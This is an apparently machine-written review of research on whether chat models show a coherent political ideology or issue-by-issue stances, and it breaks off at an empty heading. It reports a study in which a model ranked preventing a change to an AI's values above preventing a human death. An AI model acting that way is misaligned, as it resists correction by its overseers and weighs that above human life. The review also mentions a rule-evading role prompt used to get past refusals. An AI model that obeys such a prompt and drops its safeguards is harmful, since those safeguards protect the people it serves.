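# Whether chat models hold a coherent political ideology or answer issue by issue

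## What it would mean for a chat model to have an ideology

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. People ask these programs about politics, and researchers have begun to do so systematically. They give the model a questionnaire written for voters, score each answer as left or right, and average the scores into one position on a left-right scale. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) summarises most of this research as placing the models at the centre or slightly to its left.

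Researchers disagree about what a model's position on a political scale describes. A model slightly left of centre might take a mildly left-wing side on every issue. Or it might take a very liberal side on abortion and a very conservative one on policing, so that the two nearly cancel out. Its answers might also depend on the wording of the question or the role someone has given it. The average could be the same in each case, yet the models would answer a new question about immigration differently. The label "left-liberal" is useful only to the extent that it helps predict answers nobody has yet collected.

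### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

To build a chat model, a company first trains a neural network on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, only continues text. Given the opening of a socialist pamphlet or a sermon, it writes more of that pamphlet or sermon. It may follow a bare question with another question, because questions often come in lists.

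The company then puts the network through instruction tuning. It trains the network on examples of a helpful assistant's replies, then has people (or another model) compare pairs of replies and adjusts the network to make the preferred kind more likely. The result is a chat assistant with a recognisable character, usually polite, even-tempered and ready to describe itself as an AI. The default persona is the character that appears when no one has asked for a different one. A political tilt could enter through the original training text or through the tastes of the people who rated the replies.

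Written instructions can change the character again. A role prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular person or from a particular outlook, for example as a retired farmer who votes Republican. A system prompt is text that the company deploying the model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company may use it to set a tone, forbid topics or assign a role. A political score therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, and the same model may answer differently in a bank's customer-service chat than in a test with no system prompt.

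### Constraint

Political scientists had a similar difficulty with voters sixty years ago. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found the word "ideology" too muddled to use. He instead studied something he could measure, which he called constraint, meaning how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American state pension, probably also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive taxes. Constraint comes in degrees, and an ideology in this sense is a pattern in which a position on one issue predicts positions on the rest. A stance is the side taken on one issue in one answer. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, make much the same distinction for the study of texts.

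Very little of this predictability comes from logic. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget together, but as Converse pointed out, Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be keener on cutting taxes. He thought constraint came mainly from social sources. A small number of people assemble positions into packages, and everyone else learns "what goes with what", often without learning why.

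Constraint also has a dynamic sense, in which changing one opinion forces a person to change others. Coppock and Green (2022) found no such effect in a sample of political elites, even though their opinions fit together at any one moment. They suggest that this fit may arise because other people are quicker to chide elites for inconsistency, but a chat model has no political allies to do so. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that whatever consistency a model shows is a by-product of its training text and tuning. They use "ideology" only to describe behaviour, much as one might classify a legislator by her votes without claiming to know what she believes.

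Converse found that most voters show little constraint. His team sorted Americans by how they talked about parties and candidates in long interviews in 1956. Only 2.5 per cent relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9 per cent mentioned one without relying on it much. The largest share, 42 per cent, judged parties by what they did for farmers, workers or other groups. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood with the working man, but said that private business should run electric power and housing.

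People who lack the vocabulary to describe an ideology might still have organised opinions. Converse checked this by comparing the answers that candidates for Congress and ordinary citizens gave on specific policies in 1958. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the average association between pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between a domestic and a foreign issue, it was 0.25 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public.

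Later work disagrees about how much this has changed. Wattenberg's *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* argues that the constrained share of the American electorate has risen dramatically. Baldassarri and Gelman's *Partisans without Constraint* (2008) found in surveys from 1972 to 2004 that opinions had become much more closely aligned with party, but hardly more closely aligned with one another.

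### Three ways to average zero

Low constraint makes scores in the middle of the scale hard to interpret. If a liberal answer scores −1, a conservative answer +1, and an answer on neither side 0, a model that gives five liberal and five conservative answers on ten issues gets the same total as a model that takes neither side on all ten.

| Respondent | Ten answers | Average | Average distance from zero |
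|---|---|---|---|
| Has no opinions | "Don't know" ten times, each scored 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the middle option each time | Ten centrist answers, each scored 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds strong views on both sides | Five at −1, five at +1 | 0 | 1 |

All three respondents look like moderates. The average distance from zero identifies the one with strong views, but the other two can't be told apart unless the researcher recorded the reason for each zero.

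A forced-choice questionnaire, which allows only listed answers such as agree or disagree, makes the problem worse because it often has no neutral answer that scores zero. A respondent with no opinions has to guess, and random guesses on ten two-option questions split five and five about a quarter of the time. A centrist also has to pick a side on each question. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who likes the minimum wage roughly where it is. This person would say no to raising it to $20 an hour, which counts as conservative, and no to cutting it to $5, which counts as liberal.

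The pattern of a person's answers can help show whether they follow a single left-right line, reflect real but offsetting views, or are guesses. Suppose three questions are ordered from the one where the fewest people give the conservative answer to the one where the most do. A person whose views sit at some point on a single left-right line will give liberal answers (L) up to that point and conservative answers (C) after it, so the possible patterns are LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC. An answer of CLL doesn't fit. A person with real but offsetting views will give the same out-of-sequence pattern each time they are asked, while a guesser's pattern will tend to vary.

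Fowler and colleagues built a statistical model on this idea and applied it to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans. The model sorts respondents into three types: those whose answers fit a left-right line, those who seem to answer at random, and those who hold genuine views that don't fit the line. In a summary, Fowler (2022) wrote that nearly three-quarters of Americans fit the line and that most of them are moderates. On this account, the typical moderate voter holds centrist views on individual issues.

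Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, a reply to the paper of the same name, object that the method treats the two groups unequally. It lets people who fit the left-right line fall anywhere along it, but requires everyone with unaligned views to share a single profile, in effect one point. More respondents will lie near a line than near a point, whatever they think about politics. When Broockman and Lauderdale simulated voters with views on two separate dimensions, the method classed people who were liberal on one and conservative on the other as unaligned, but classed many people with the opposite combination as moderates.

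I̶t seems to me a good objection.

The three-quarters figure depends too heavily on how the method defines its types, but that does not mean the typical moderate holds extreme views that cancel out. One check on actual policies supports Fowler and colleagues. In a survey with two minimum-wage questions, the respondents whom the method classed as moderate were the most likely to reject both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15.

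### Coherent on which map?

All of this assumes a left-right scale. Researchers who would rather derive the scale from the answers often use principal component analysis. They start with a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. The procedure gives each question a weight and adds up each respondent's weighted answers, choosing the weights that spread the respondents' totals as far apart as possible. This weighted sum is the first component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

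The first component captures more of the variation in the answers when constraint is higher. If the answers to ten questions all correlate with one another at 0.5, it accounts for 55 per cent of the variation. At 0.2 it accounts for 28 per cent, and if the answers are uncorrelated it accounts for 10 per cent, the same as any single question. Converse made the same point about factor analysis, a closely related method, which suited the candidates' answers but not the public's, because those had almost no structure to detect.

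The procedure needs many respondents who differ. One chat model answering a questionnaire once supplies a single row of data, which isn't enough to calculate correlations between answers. Researchers therefore have to place the model on a map based on human answers or make a new one from the answers of many models, or of one model in many roles. These approaches can produce different maps.

Whether a set of positions looks coherent also depends on how many dimensions are used to describe it. Suppose that five of the ten issues above are economic and five are social. A consistent libertarian, who wants the state out of both markets and private life, scores +1 on the first five and −1 on the others. On a single left-right scale, this person is the respondent with offsetting views. On separate economic and social scales, the same person is at one end of each, and their answers are easy to predict.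 When Fowler and colleagues allowed a second dimension, the share of voters whose views seemed to fit no pattern fell.

Which political positions go together also varies between countries and periods. Converse noted that Peronism in Argentina and Fascism in Italy combined ideas that outside observers did not expect together. He also noted that the American temperance movement, by his day allied with the small-town right, had once had important allies on the urban left. A chat model whose positions seem incoherent when compared with those of American parties might therefore seem coherent when compared with those of another country's parties.

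The political positions of people who talk to chat models also do not fit neatly on a single scale. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Zu used a language model to find messages in which users took a political position and to score each position on an economic and a social axis. The two scores correlated at 0.21 in a collection from public ChatGPT services, 0.27 in conversations that users had shared by link, and 0.36 on a site for comparing models. Even at 0.36, one score accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the other.

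These figures describe conversations rather than people, and cover only the minority of political conversations in which a user took a side. Noise in the machine scoring probably lowers them. A second model's economic scores correlated with the first's at 0.71, and if the social scores are about as noisy, the underlying correlations would be nearer 0.3 to 0.5. Even then, a chat model whose economic and social positions were only weakly correlated would resemble its users.

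### Three kinds of consistency

Studies that call a chat model "consistent" or "inconsistent" have often tested quite different things. One test is to reword a question and check whether the answer stays the same. A model that agrees that the rich should pay more tax ought to disagree that the rich already pay enough. Another test compares answers on related issues to measure what Converse called constraint. A third changes the role or setting and checks whether the model takes the same position in a survey, an essay and a conversation with a self-described conservative.

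A model that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. For example, a model could oppose gun control and support abortion rights under every wording, so its answers would be stable without fitting the usual American combination of views. People show a similar pattern. Fowler and colleagues cite earlier research in which a person's past answer to a question predicted their next answer to it better than their average ideology did. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American voters and report that the models' answers barely changed on repetition but ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative across topics.

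A model can also give coherent answers that change with the prompt. It might give consistently left-liberal answers to a standard questionnaire but lose that consistency when someone reverses the statements, because it tends to agree with whatever it reads. Or its answers might stay left-liberal through every rewording but become just as consistently conservative under a role prompt. That change alone is weak evidence against an ideology, since the model was following an instruction to play a role. It is stronger evidence if the model's default persona is also a role of that kind.

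## The case that chat models hold one left-liberal position

The simplest view is that a chat model's average position across political questions describes its politics well. Without a role prompt, a chat model answers these questions much as a person on the moderate left would, and so do models from rival companies. They keep doing so when researchers repeat or reword the questions. Someone could therefore make a decent guess at a new chat model's politics without knowing anything else about it.

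The earliest evidence came from ChatGPT. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Rozado gave it 15 political orientation tests in 2023 and found left-leaning preferences in 14. The same year, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave it 630 statements from voting-advice questionnaires, which tell voters which parties they agree with, and found a pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation. By 2024 Rozado had tested 24 conversational models, and most came out left of centre on both economic and social questions.

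### Twenty-five models out of 26

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with three public quizzes on 26 models from 14 developers, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass, has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and four possible answers from strongly agree to strongly disagree. It scores the taker from −10 to +10 on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The other two, SapplyValues and 8Values, allow a neutral answer and score cultural attitudes separately from attitudes to state power. Each model took each quiz ten times, in a new conversation each time.

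On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map (the abstract gives 96.3 per cent). The exception was Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, which was also economically left and only just on the authoritarian side. The average model sat 3.7 points to the left and 4.3 points towards the libertarian end. Counting each model's average score on all three quizzes gives a fuller picture:

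| Quiz | Economically left | Culturally progressive | Libertarian on state power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 26 of 26 | no separate score | 25 of 26 (social axis) |
| SapplyValues | 25 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| 8Values | 25 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 23 of 26 |

The results in the first two columns are unusually uniform for this kind of research. Grok 4 is the only model to score right of the midpoint on economics, and it does so on two of the three quizzes. No model scores as culturally conservative on either quiz that measures cultural views.

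The evidence for the "libertarian" half of the label is much weaker. The same models lean towards liberty on one quiz and, mostly by a point or two, towards authority on another. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the social axis of the Political Compass had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority axis of SapplyValues, but a strong one (0.72) with cultural progressivism. A model's "libertarian" score on the Political Compass therefore seems mainly to reflect liberal answers on topics such as sexuality and religion. "Left-liberal" in the everyday sense fits the results better than "left-libertarian".

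Models in the libertarian-left quadrant can still be far apart. IBM's Granite 3.3 scored −1.9 on economics and −1.4 on the social axis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −6.5 and −7.8, so the two would disagree on many questions. When Sakhawat and colleagues added the seven models from a second experiment, two of which had already been in the first, the share in the quadrant fell to 93.9 per cent. One of the seven, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored +3.0 on economics, which put it outside the quadrant and more than three points to the right of any other model.

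In the same paper, Sakhawat and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, counting the permitted answer to which each model assigned the highest probability. Tuning moved the larger model's economic score on the Political Compass from −0.5 to −4.2, but the smaller one's only from −0.6 to −1.0. Both also became more progressive on SapplyValues. Two models from one family are too few to settle where the lean comes from, but the results suggest that much of it can arise late in training.

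### A looser cluster on American survey questions

The Political Compass covers globalisation, astrology and abstract art as well as policy. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead used questions from established American opinion surveys, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the presidential race. They tested 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, asking each model every question ten times. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but its models date from April 2023 to September 2024, so it describes an older generation.

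Peng and colleagues coded each answer on a polarised topic as Democratic, Republican or neutral. The first step of their score is the number of Democratic answers minus the number of Republican ones, divided by the total. This runs from −1 to +1. They then shrink the result according to how scattered the answers are, using entropy, a measure that is zero when every answer falls in one category and reaches its maximum of 1.58 when the three categories are equally common:

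score = direction × (1 − entropy / 1.58)

Suppose a model gives eight Democratic answers and two Republican ones. Its direction is 0.6 and its entropy is 0.72, so its score is about 0.33. Peng and colleagues would call this model centre-left, although it took the Democratic side four times out of five. The entropy penalty moves inconsistent models' scores towards the middle, where neutral models also score.

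Of the 41 models that gave enough usable answers, 10 scored as left-leaning, 19 as centre-left and 12 as centre-right. None scored as strongly right-leaning, though Google's Gemma 2 27B, at −0.39, was just short of the −0.4 cut-off. Centre-right was the most common label among the American models.

This result is less uniform than the one from the Political Compass. The average (0.23) is on the left, as the view predicts, but nearly three in ten models are on the right, compared with none on the economic axis in the first round of Sakhawat and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects a change over time. Many models also declined to answer. Peng and colleagues got usable replies 66 per cent of the time on average, and only 45 per cent from closed models, whose developers don't release the trained network. When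 a model refused, they tried again with a prompt telling it to pretend to be a character who ignores the model's usual rules. Most models answered similarly under both prompts, but some of the data still comes from a role rather than the default persona.

Studies using other formats also find a left-wing lean. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) scored models on the Wahl-O-Mat, the voting-advice questionnaire for the German federal election, and found that they leaned towards left-wing parties. The lean was strongest in the larger models, although Peng and colleagues found no reliable effect of size. The language of the conversation also changed the results. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. This finding is useful alongside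 the quiz scores, which could be an artefact of the quiz, because the users judged the models' responses directly.

### How steady the scores are

A shared region would mean little if each model's scores varied widely from one attempt to the next. Sakhawat and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between models. They gave seven models each statement after ten different introductions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" and "How do you feel about the following proposition:". On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the model's identity explained 97 per cent of the variation and the introduction about half of one per cent. The model's identity explained between 90 and 98 per cent on the other main axes, but only 73 per cent on the authority axis of SapplyValues.

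These percentages depend on how far apart the models are, as well as on how consistently each model scores. If all seven had given identical scores, the model's identity would have explained nothing. Grok 4.1 Fast, far to the right of the rest, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the spread between models on economics, but the published averages and spreads still give a figure of about 96 per cent without it. The absolute changes in score are more informative. Changing the introduction typically moved a model by between 0.1 and 0.4 points on a 20-point scale.

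The test was mild. It varied the introductions but kept the default persona and the exact wording of the statements, and every model had to reply with a bare answer code. When Bućan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the role prompt, the model's identity explained under 3 per cent of the variation, so the two figures measure different things.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had already given an older generation of models a harder test. They used GPT-4 to generate topics, questions and rewordings, and checked much of the material by hand, which gave them about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They then measured consistency across rewordings of one question, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

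For this measure, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to pick the answer supporting the topic and the answer opposing it on each question. They then found the distribution closest to all the distributions in a set and took the average distance from it, using a standard statistic, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A model whose probabilities never changed would score zero, while one that supported euthanasia in answer to the first question and opposed it in answer to the second would score high.

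Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), had an average inconsistency of 0.19 across related questions on controversial American topics, compared with 0.29 for human participants who took the same test. Moore and colleagues had expected the models to be less consistent, but concluded that the large ones were about as consistent as people, or more so, both on related questions and on rewordings of the same question.

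But the consistency was uneven. Llama 3's inconsistency score was zero on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, though for GPT-4o the gap was only about 17 per cent. Most models were also somewhat less consistent when writing open-ended answers than when choosing from a list. This weakens the case that the models hold one left-liberal position, because a political position would matter most on controversial subjects and in open-ended answers.

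### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and claimed that models develop coherent preferences in general, including political ones, as they get larger. According to Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Mazeika's team had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving money to saving lives.

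From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. They used a model from psychology, due to Louis Thurstone, in which each outcome A has an average utility μ and a noise level σ. On each comparison, the outcome's momentary value is a random draw around its average, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing A over B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

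where Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative probability. If A and B have equal utilities, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. If 500 utilities and 500 noise levels can predict a model's choices well, its preferences must be largely consistent, with few loops in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with scale and that models from different developers converged on similar utilities. The results also held when they translated the prompts into seven languages, changed the phrasing and option labels, and inserted unrelated text.

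This evidence appeals to people who think a model has a position, because a fitted utility predicts choices that no one has yet put to the model. But a model can have perfectly coherent utilities, or give stable answers, and still lack constraint.

Trhlik and colleagues challenged the claim on different grounds. They pointed out that unrelated text and new option labels don't change the model's task, whereas in practice people ask models to write things. They therefore told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and that choosing between two outcomes was part of the job. In a fifth condition, they asked the question alone. They used 50 of the outcomes, covering human life, money, animals, world events, and the power and survival of AI systems, and collected 122,500 choices from each model.

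The rankings of the 50 outcomes were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two contexts. But about 61 per cent of outcomes had a statistically significant change in rank between at least one pair of contexts.

The trade-off rates moved more. Dividing one outcome's utility by another's shows roughly how many times more the model values the first, for instance saving a life compared with gaining a million dollars. Trhlik and colleagues computed this rate in all five contexts and compared the largest with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. That ratio was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive to context. In the school-essay condition, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions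 where the death could occur. In three of the other four conditions, it did so for no region.

The 2.47 figure compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, which produces a gap even from random noise, and ratios vary widely when one of the utilities is close to zero. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55 times. Still, a companion experiment suggests that context matters more than noise does. Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries, for example on which is more democratic or has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the results in 37 per cent of tests, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent and changing the randomness setting in 5 per cent.

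None of the 50 outcomes is an ordinary party-political issue such as tax or abortion, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's politics change when it writes a school essay. It does weaken the assumption behind most of the quiz results that a bare question reveals a model's general position. Nearly every political quiz uses bare questions, and in the country experiment the bare question moved all five models towards favouring richer countries, compared with their own averages across contexts.

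### From a common lean to an ideology

Even if every model consistently landed in the same place on the political spectrum, its position on one issue might not predict its position on another. If each of a large number of models took the liberal side on a different random 70 per cent of issues and the conservative side on the rest, and never changed its answers, fewer than one in a thousand would give more conservative answers than liberal ones on a 62-question quiz. The models would cluster on the left with near-perfect reliability.

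These models would have no constraint. Knowing that one of them favours gun control would not change the 70 per cent chance that it supports abortion rights. The label "left-liberal" would predict answers better than a coin toss, but only because liberal answers are common, and it would still be wrong on three issues in ten however many other answers a researcher had collected.

In the average scores that Sakhawat and colleagues published for 26 models, the economic and social axes of the Political Compass have a correlation of about 0.65. Models further to the left on economics tend to be more socially liberal. The correlation rises to about 0.84 without Grok 4, which is nearly neutral on economics and strongly liberal on social questions. In people, a correlation this strong between economic and social scores would look like an ideology.

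Answering style could explain part of this pattern, because a model that tends to choose "strongly agree" where another chooses "agree" will score further from zero on both axes, whatever the issues. Eight of the 26 models also come from OpenAI, and related models are likely to resemble one another. The pattern is weak in the seven-model experiment, where Sakhawat and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.34 between different traits on the same quiz and 0.18 between different traits on different quizzes. Much of that weakness probably comes from Grok 4.1 Fast, which combines right-wing economics with liberal social views. With so few models, one unusual model can determine whether the results seem to show an ideology.

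A model's quiz scores also did not significantly predict its errors in rating the political slant of news articles, though with 26 models, only a fairly strong relationship would have shown up. Sakhawat and colleagues had the models rate 1,063 articles and compared the results with published ratings of the outlets. On average, the models placed articles slightly further left than the published ratings did, and they were worse at recognising far-right articles than far-left ones.

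Peng and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model's answers on some issues predict its answers on others. Besides the polarised topics, they asked about climate change, discrimination, foreign policy, misinformation and the country's most important problems, and sorted 34 models into four groups by their answers. A model's left-right score was loosely related to its group. Centre-right models were most often in a group with little concern for climate change and foreign affairs, as an American observer might expect. Other centre-right models, with similar scores on abortion and immigration, were in the group most concerned about discrimination.

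## The case that they hold a mixture of positions, issue by issue

If chat models hold a mixture of positions on issues such as welfare, policing and abortion, one would expect models with similar left-right scores to disagree about discrimination.

If models hold a mixture of positions, a model that takes an unusual side on gun control should take it again when asked other questions about guns, but its position on guns should be a poor guide to its position on abortion. If models instead held one left-liberal position across issues, departures from it would be noise, and there would be no reason for them to recur.

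### Discarding the unreliable answers

In an early test, *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues called a preference on a single policy a "political bias" and a consistent set of preferences a "political worldview", which is close to the difference between a stance and an ideology.

The study's 239 statements came from voting-advice questionnaires for elections between 2021 and 2023 in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. One Polish statement was that taxes on top earners should rise, and a German one was that facial recognition should be allowed in public video surveillance. Each statement had three paraphrases, a negated version and an opposite version that avoided the word "not". For example, a statement that taxes should rise would come with one that they should not rise and another that they should fall.

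Ceron and colleagues gave the English versions to six models with six different instructions, such as asking whether the model agreed or disagreed, or telling it to classify the statement as favourable or detrimental. They presented each instruction with the options in both orders, and the model answered every prompt 30 times. They counted a result as clear only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of favourable replies contained neither 45 nor 55 per cent. In practice, about 22 of the 30 replies had to be on the same side.

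The model also had to give the same answer to the paraphrases and the reordered options, and the reverse answer to the negated and opposite versions. Ceron and colleagues based their political analysis only on statements that passed every test, which screens out answers from a model that agrees with whatever it reads.

The models had trouble with negated statements. Ceron and colleagues compared them with six students, who answered a sample of 50 statements, and measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement between two sets of answers and −1 a perfect reversal. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, was almost as consistent as the students across paraphrases (0.89 against 0.90), but it reversed its answers less reliably than they did when the statements were negated (−0.36 against −0.69).

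The remaining answers were closest to those of left-wing parties. Left-wing parties had tended to agree with the original statements and right-wing parties to disagree, so a model could have looked left-wing just by agreeing often. Ceron and colleagues therefore looked separately at the statements the models rejected, and found the same left-wing lean.

The pattern was less uniform when Ceron and colleagues sorted the statements into eight policy issues. The medium-sized and large models favoured a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and environmental protection. But most also favoured law and order, and they moderately favoured liberal economic policy, both usually positions of the right. They had no clear stance on restricting migration, and only one model favoured an open foreign policy. The researchers concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview.

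Two details of the method weaken the contrast. The score for an issue is divided by the total number of statements on that issue, including those the model answered unreliably, which pulls the score towards zero. A score near zero on migration could therefore mean that the model has balanced views or that it has few stable ones. The coders who sorted the statements by issue also agreed least about law and order, which produced the most striking right-wing result (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.88 for migration).

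Later results on law and order are weaker. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) covers the same eight issues with a different set of models, most of which showed hardly any preference on law and order. The models mostly opposed restrictive migration policy and liberal economic policy, so their profile is more uniformly left-wing than the one Ceron and colleagues found. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and found a significant left-wing lean in 9 of 13 policy categories, but not in security or foreign policy. The left-wing lean seems to weaken on order and security, but the evidence that models lean right there comes mainly from a handful of older models.

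Models also hold some stances more firmly than others. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that some stances changed with the prompt, but none of the prompting techniques it tested changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt was in.

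### Legislators, justices and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with three groups of Americans whose politics researchers already know how to measure. The first group was members of Congress. Each model was told to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and vote Yay, Nay or Abstain in 1,221 floor votes held in Congress since 2007. The researchers then used a standard method called W-NOMINATE to place the models and 1,327 legislators on one map, where those who vote alike are close together. The models look moderate on this map because the two parties barely overlap on its main axis and the models are spread across most of the gap between them.

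The map's second axis usually reflects civil rights and social justice, and Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as very liberal on it. But they put conservative attitudes at the top of this axis and most of the models above the Republicans, so the result is hard to interpret.

The second comparison had the models rule as Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. Votes by individual justices were available for 1,444 of them. Every model that gave enough usable answers was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and a few were also to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the court's liberals. Aldahoul and colleagues still call most of the models quite moderate by this standard. Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, but that is weak evidence of moderation because so many cases end in unanimous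 or nearly unanimous rulings.

The third comparison used the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. Aldahoul and colleagues told the models to pretend to be voters and gave them 46 of the survey's policy questions. They used principal component analysis to reduce each voter's and each model's answers to one left-right score. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. All 41 models in this comparison scored below zero. The most liberal, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

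GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shifted most between roles. It was among the most conservative models as a legislator, among those nearest the centre as a justice and among the most liberal as a voter. This is weaker evidence against a single ideology than it appears, because each time Aldahoul and colleagues changed the role, they also changed the questions, the people they compared the model with and the statistical method. To isolate the effect of the role, they would need to ask the model the same questions in every role.

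GLM 5 Turbo is also a weak example because its score as a voter depends heavily on one prompt. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction that told it to answer as a voter, only 19 per cent of its answers were still usable for comparison, and when they removed the role, none were. Most other models gave much the same survey answers without the role.

A very small model can end up almost anywhere on a political map if it chooses options by their place in the list. Llama 3.2 1B was one of the most liberal legislators on the W-NOMINATE map, yet a simpler count of agreement with each party in the 118th Congress made it one of the two most Republican-leaning. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the order of Yay, Nay and Abstain, its votes in that Congress agreed with one another no better than chance.

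### Positions on single issues

The survey results for each issue avoid many of these problems, because the role, the voters and the method stay the same. Aldahoul and colleagues scored the models on each topic so that 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. These are some of the scores for 2022:

| | Health care | Spending | Climate | Immigration | Abortion | Gun control | Policing |
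|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| Mistral Large | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | −0.21 | 0.02 | −0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.45 |

GPT-4o is close to uniformly liberal across issues. Mistral Large is more liberal than the average strong Democrat on health care, immigration and abortion, but nearly as conservative as the average strong Republican on policing. Phi 3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, is more liberal than GPT-4o on climate but more conservative than the average strong Republican on guns and policing.

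Across all the models and issues in the 2022 and 2024 surveys, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The first figure is less extreme than it sounds, because some strong Democrats occasionally give a conservative answer, so anyone who gives only liberal answers will be to the left of their average. On health care, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, −0.21, which suggests that they all gave the same answers to a few questions.

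The conservative positions cluster on a few issues. In 2022, 12 of the 312 scores were above 1. Five were on gun control, three each on policing and abortion, and one on immigration. None was on health care, spending or climate. The typical model's position also varied by issue. On health care, 35 of the 39 models were to the left of the average strong Democrat, while on gun control 20 were to the right of the median voter. The gap between issues should be smaller if a model's average described its politics well.

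Each single-issue score comes from only four to eight questions, so one or two unusual answers can change it a lot. A second survey, from 2024, is a useful check because it used different questions.

Five models leaned right on topics that included gun control for both 2022 and 2024. For 2022, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Phi 3.5 MoE, Phi 4 and two Grok models were all to the right of the average strong Republican on gun control. For 2024, Aldahoul and colleagues combined gun control with policing, and the same five models scored between 0.99 and 1.63 on the combined topic. At least 31 of the 39 models were to the right of the median voter on that topic.

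The conservative positions on abortion mostly faded. Claude 4.6 Sonnet went from 0.70 in 2022 to −0.21 in 2024, Phi 4 from 0.66 to −0.39, and Falcon 3 from 1.23 to 0.50. These models may have reacted to particular abortion questions in 2022 rather than holding a general position on abortion. Mistral Large's stance on policing can't be checked separately, because the 2024 scores combine policing with guns. On the combined topic, the model was to the left of the average strong Democrat.

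### What the variance measures

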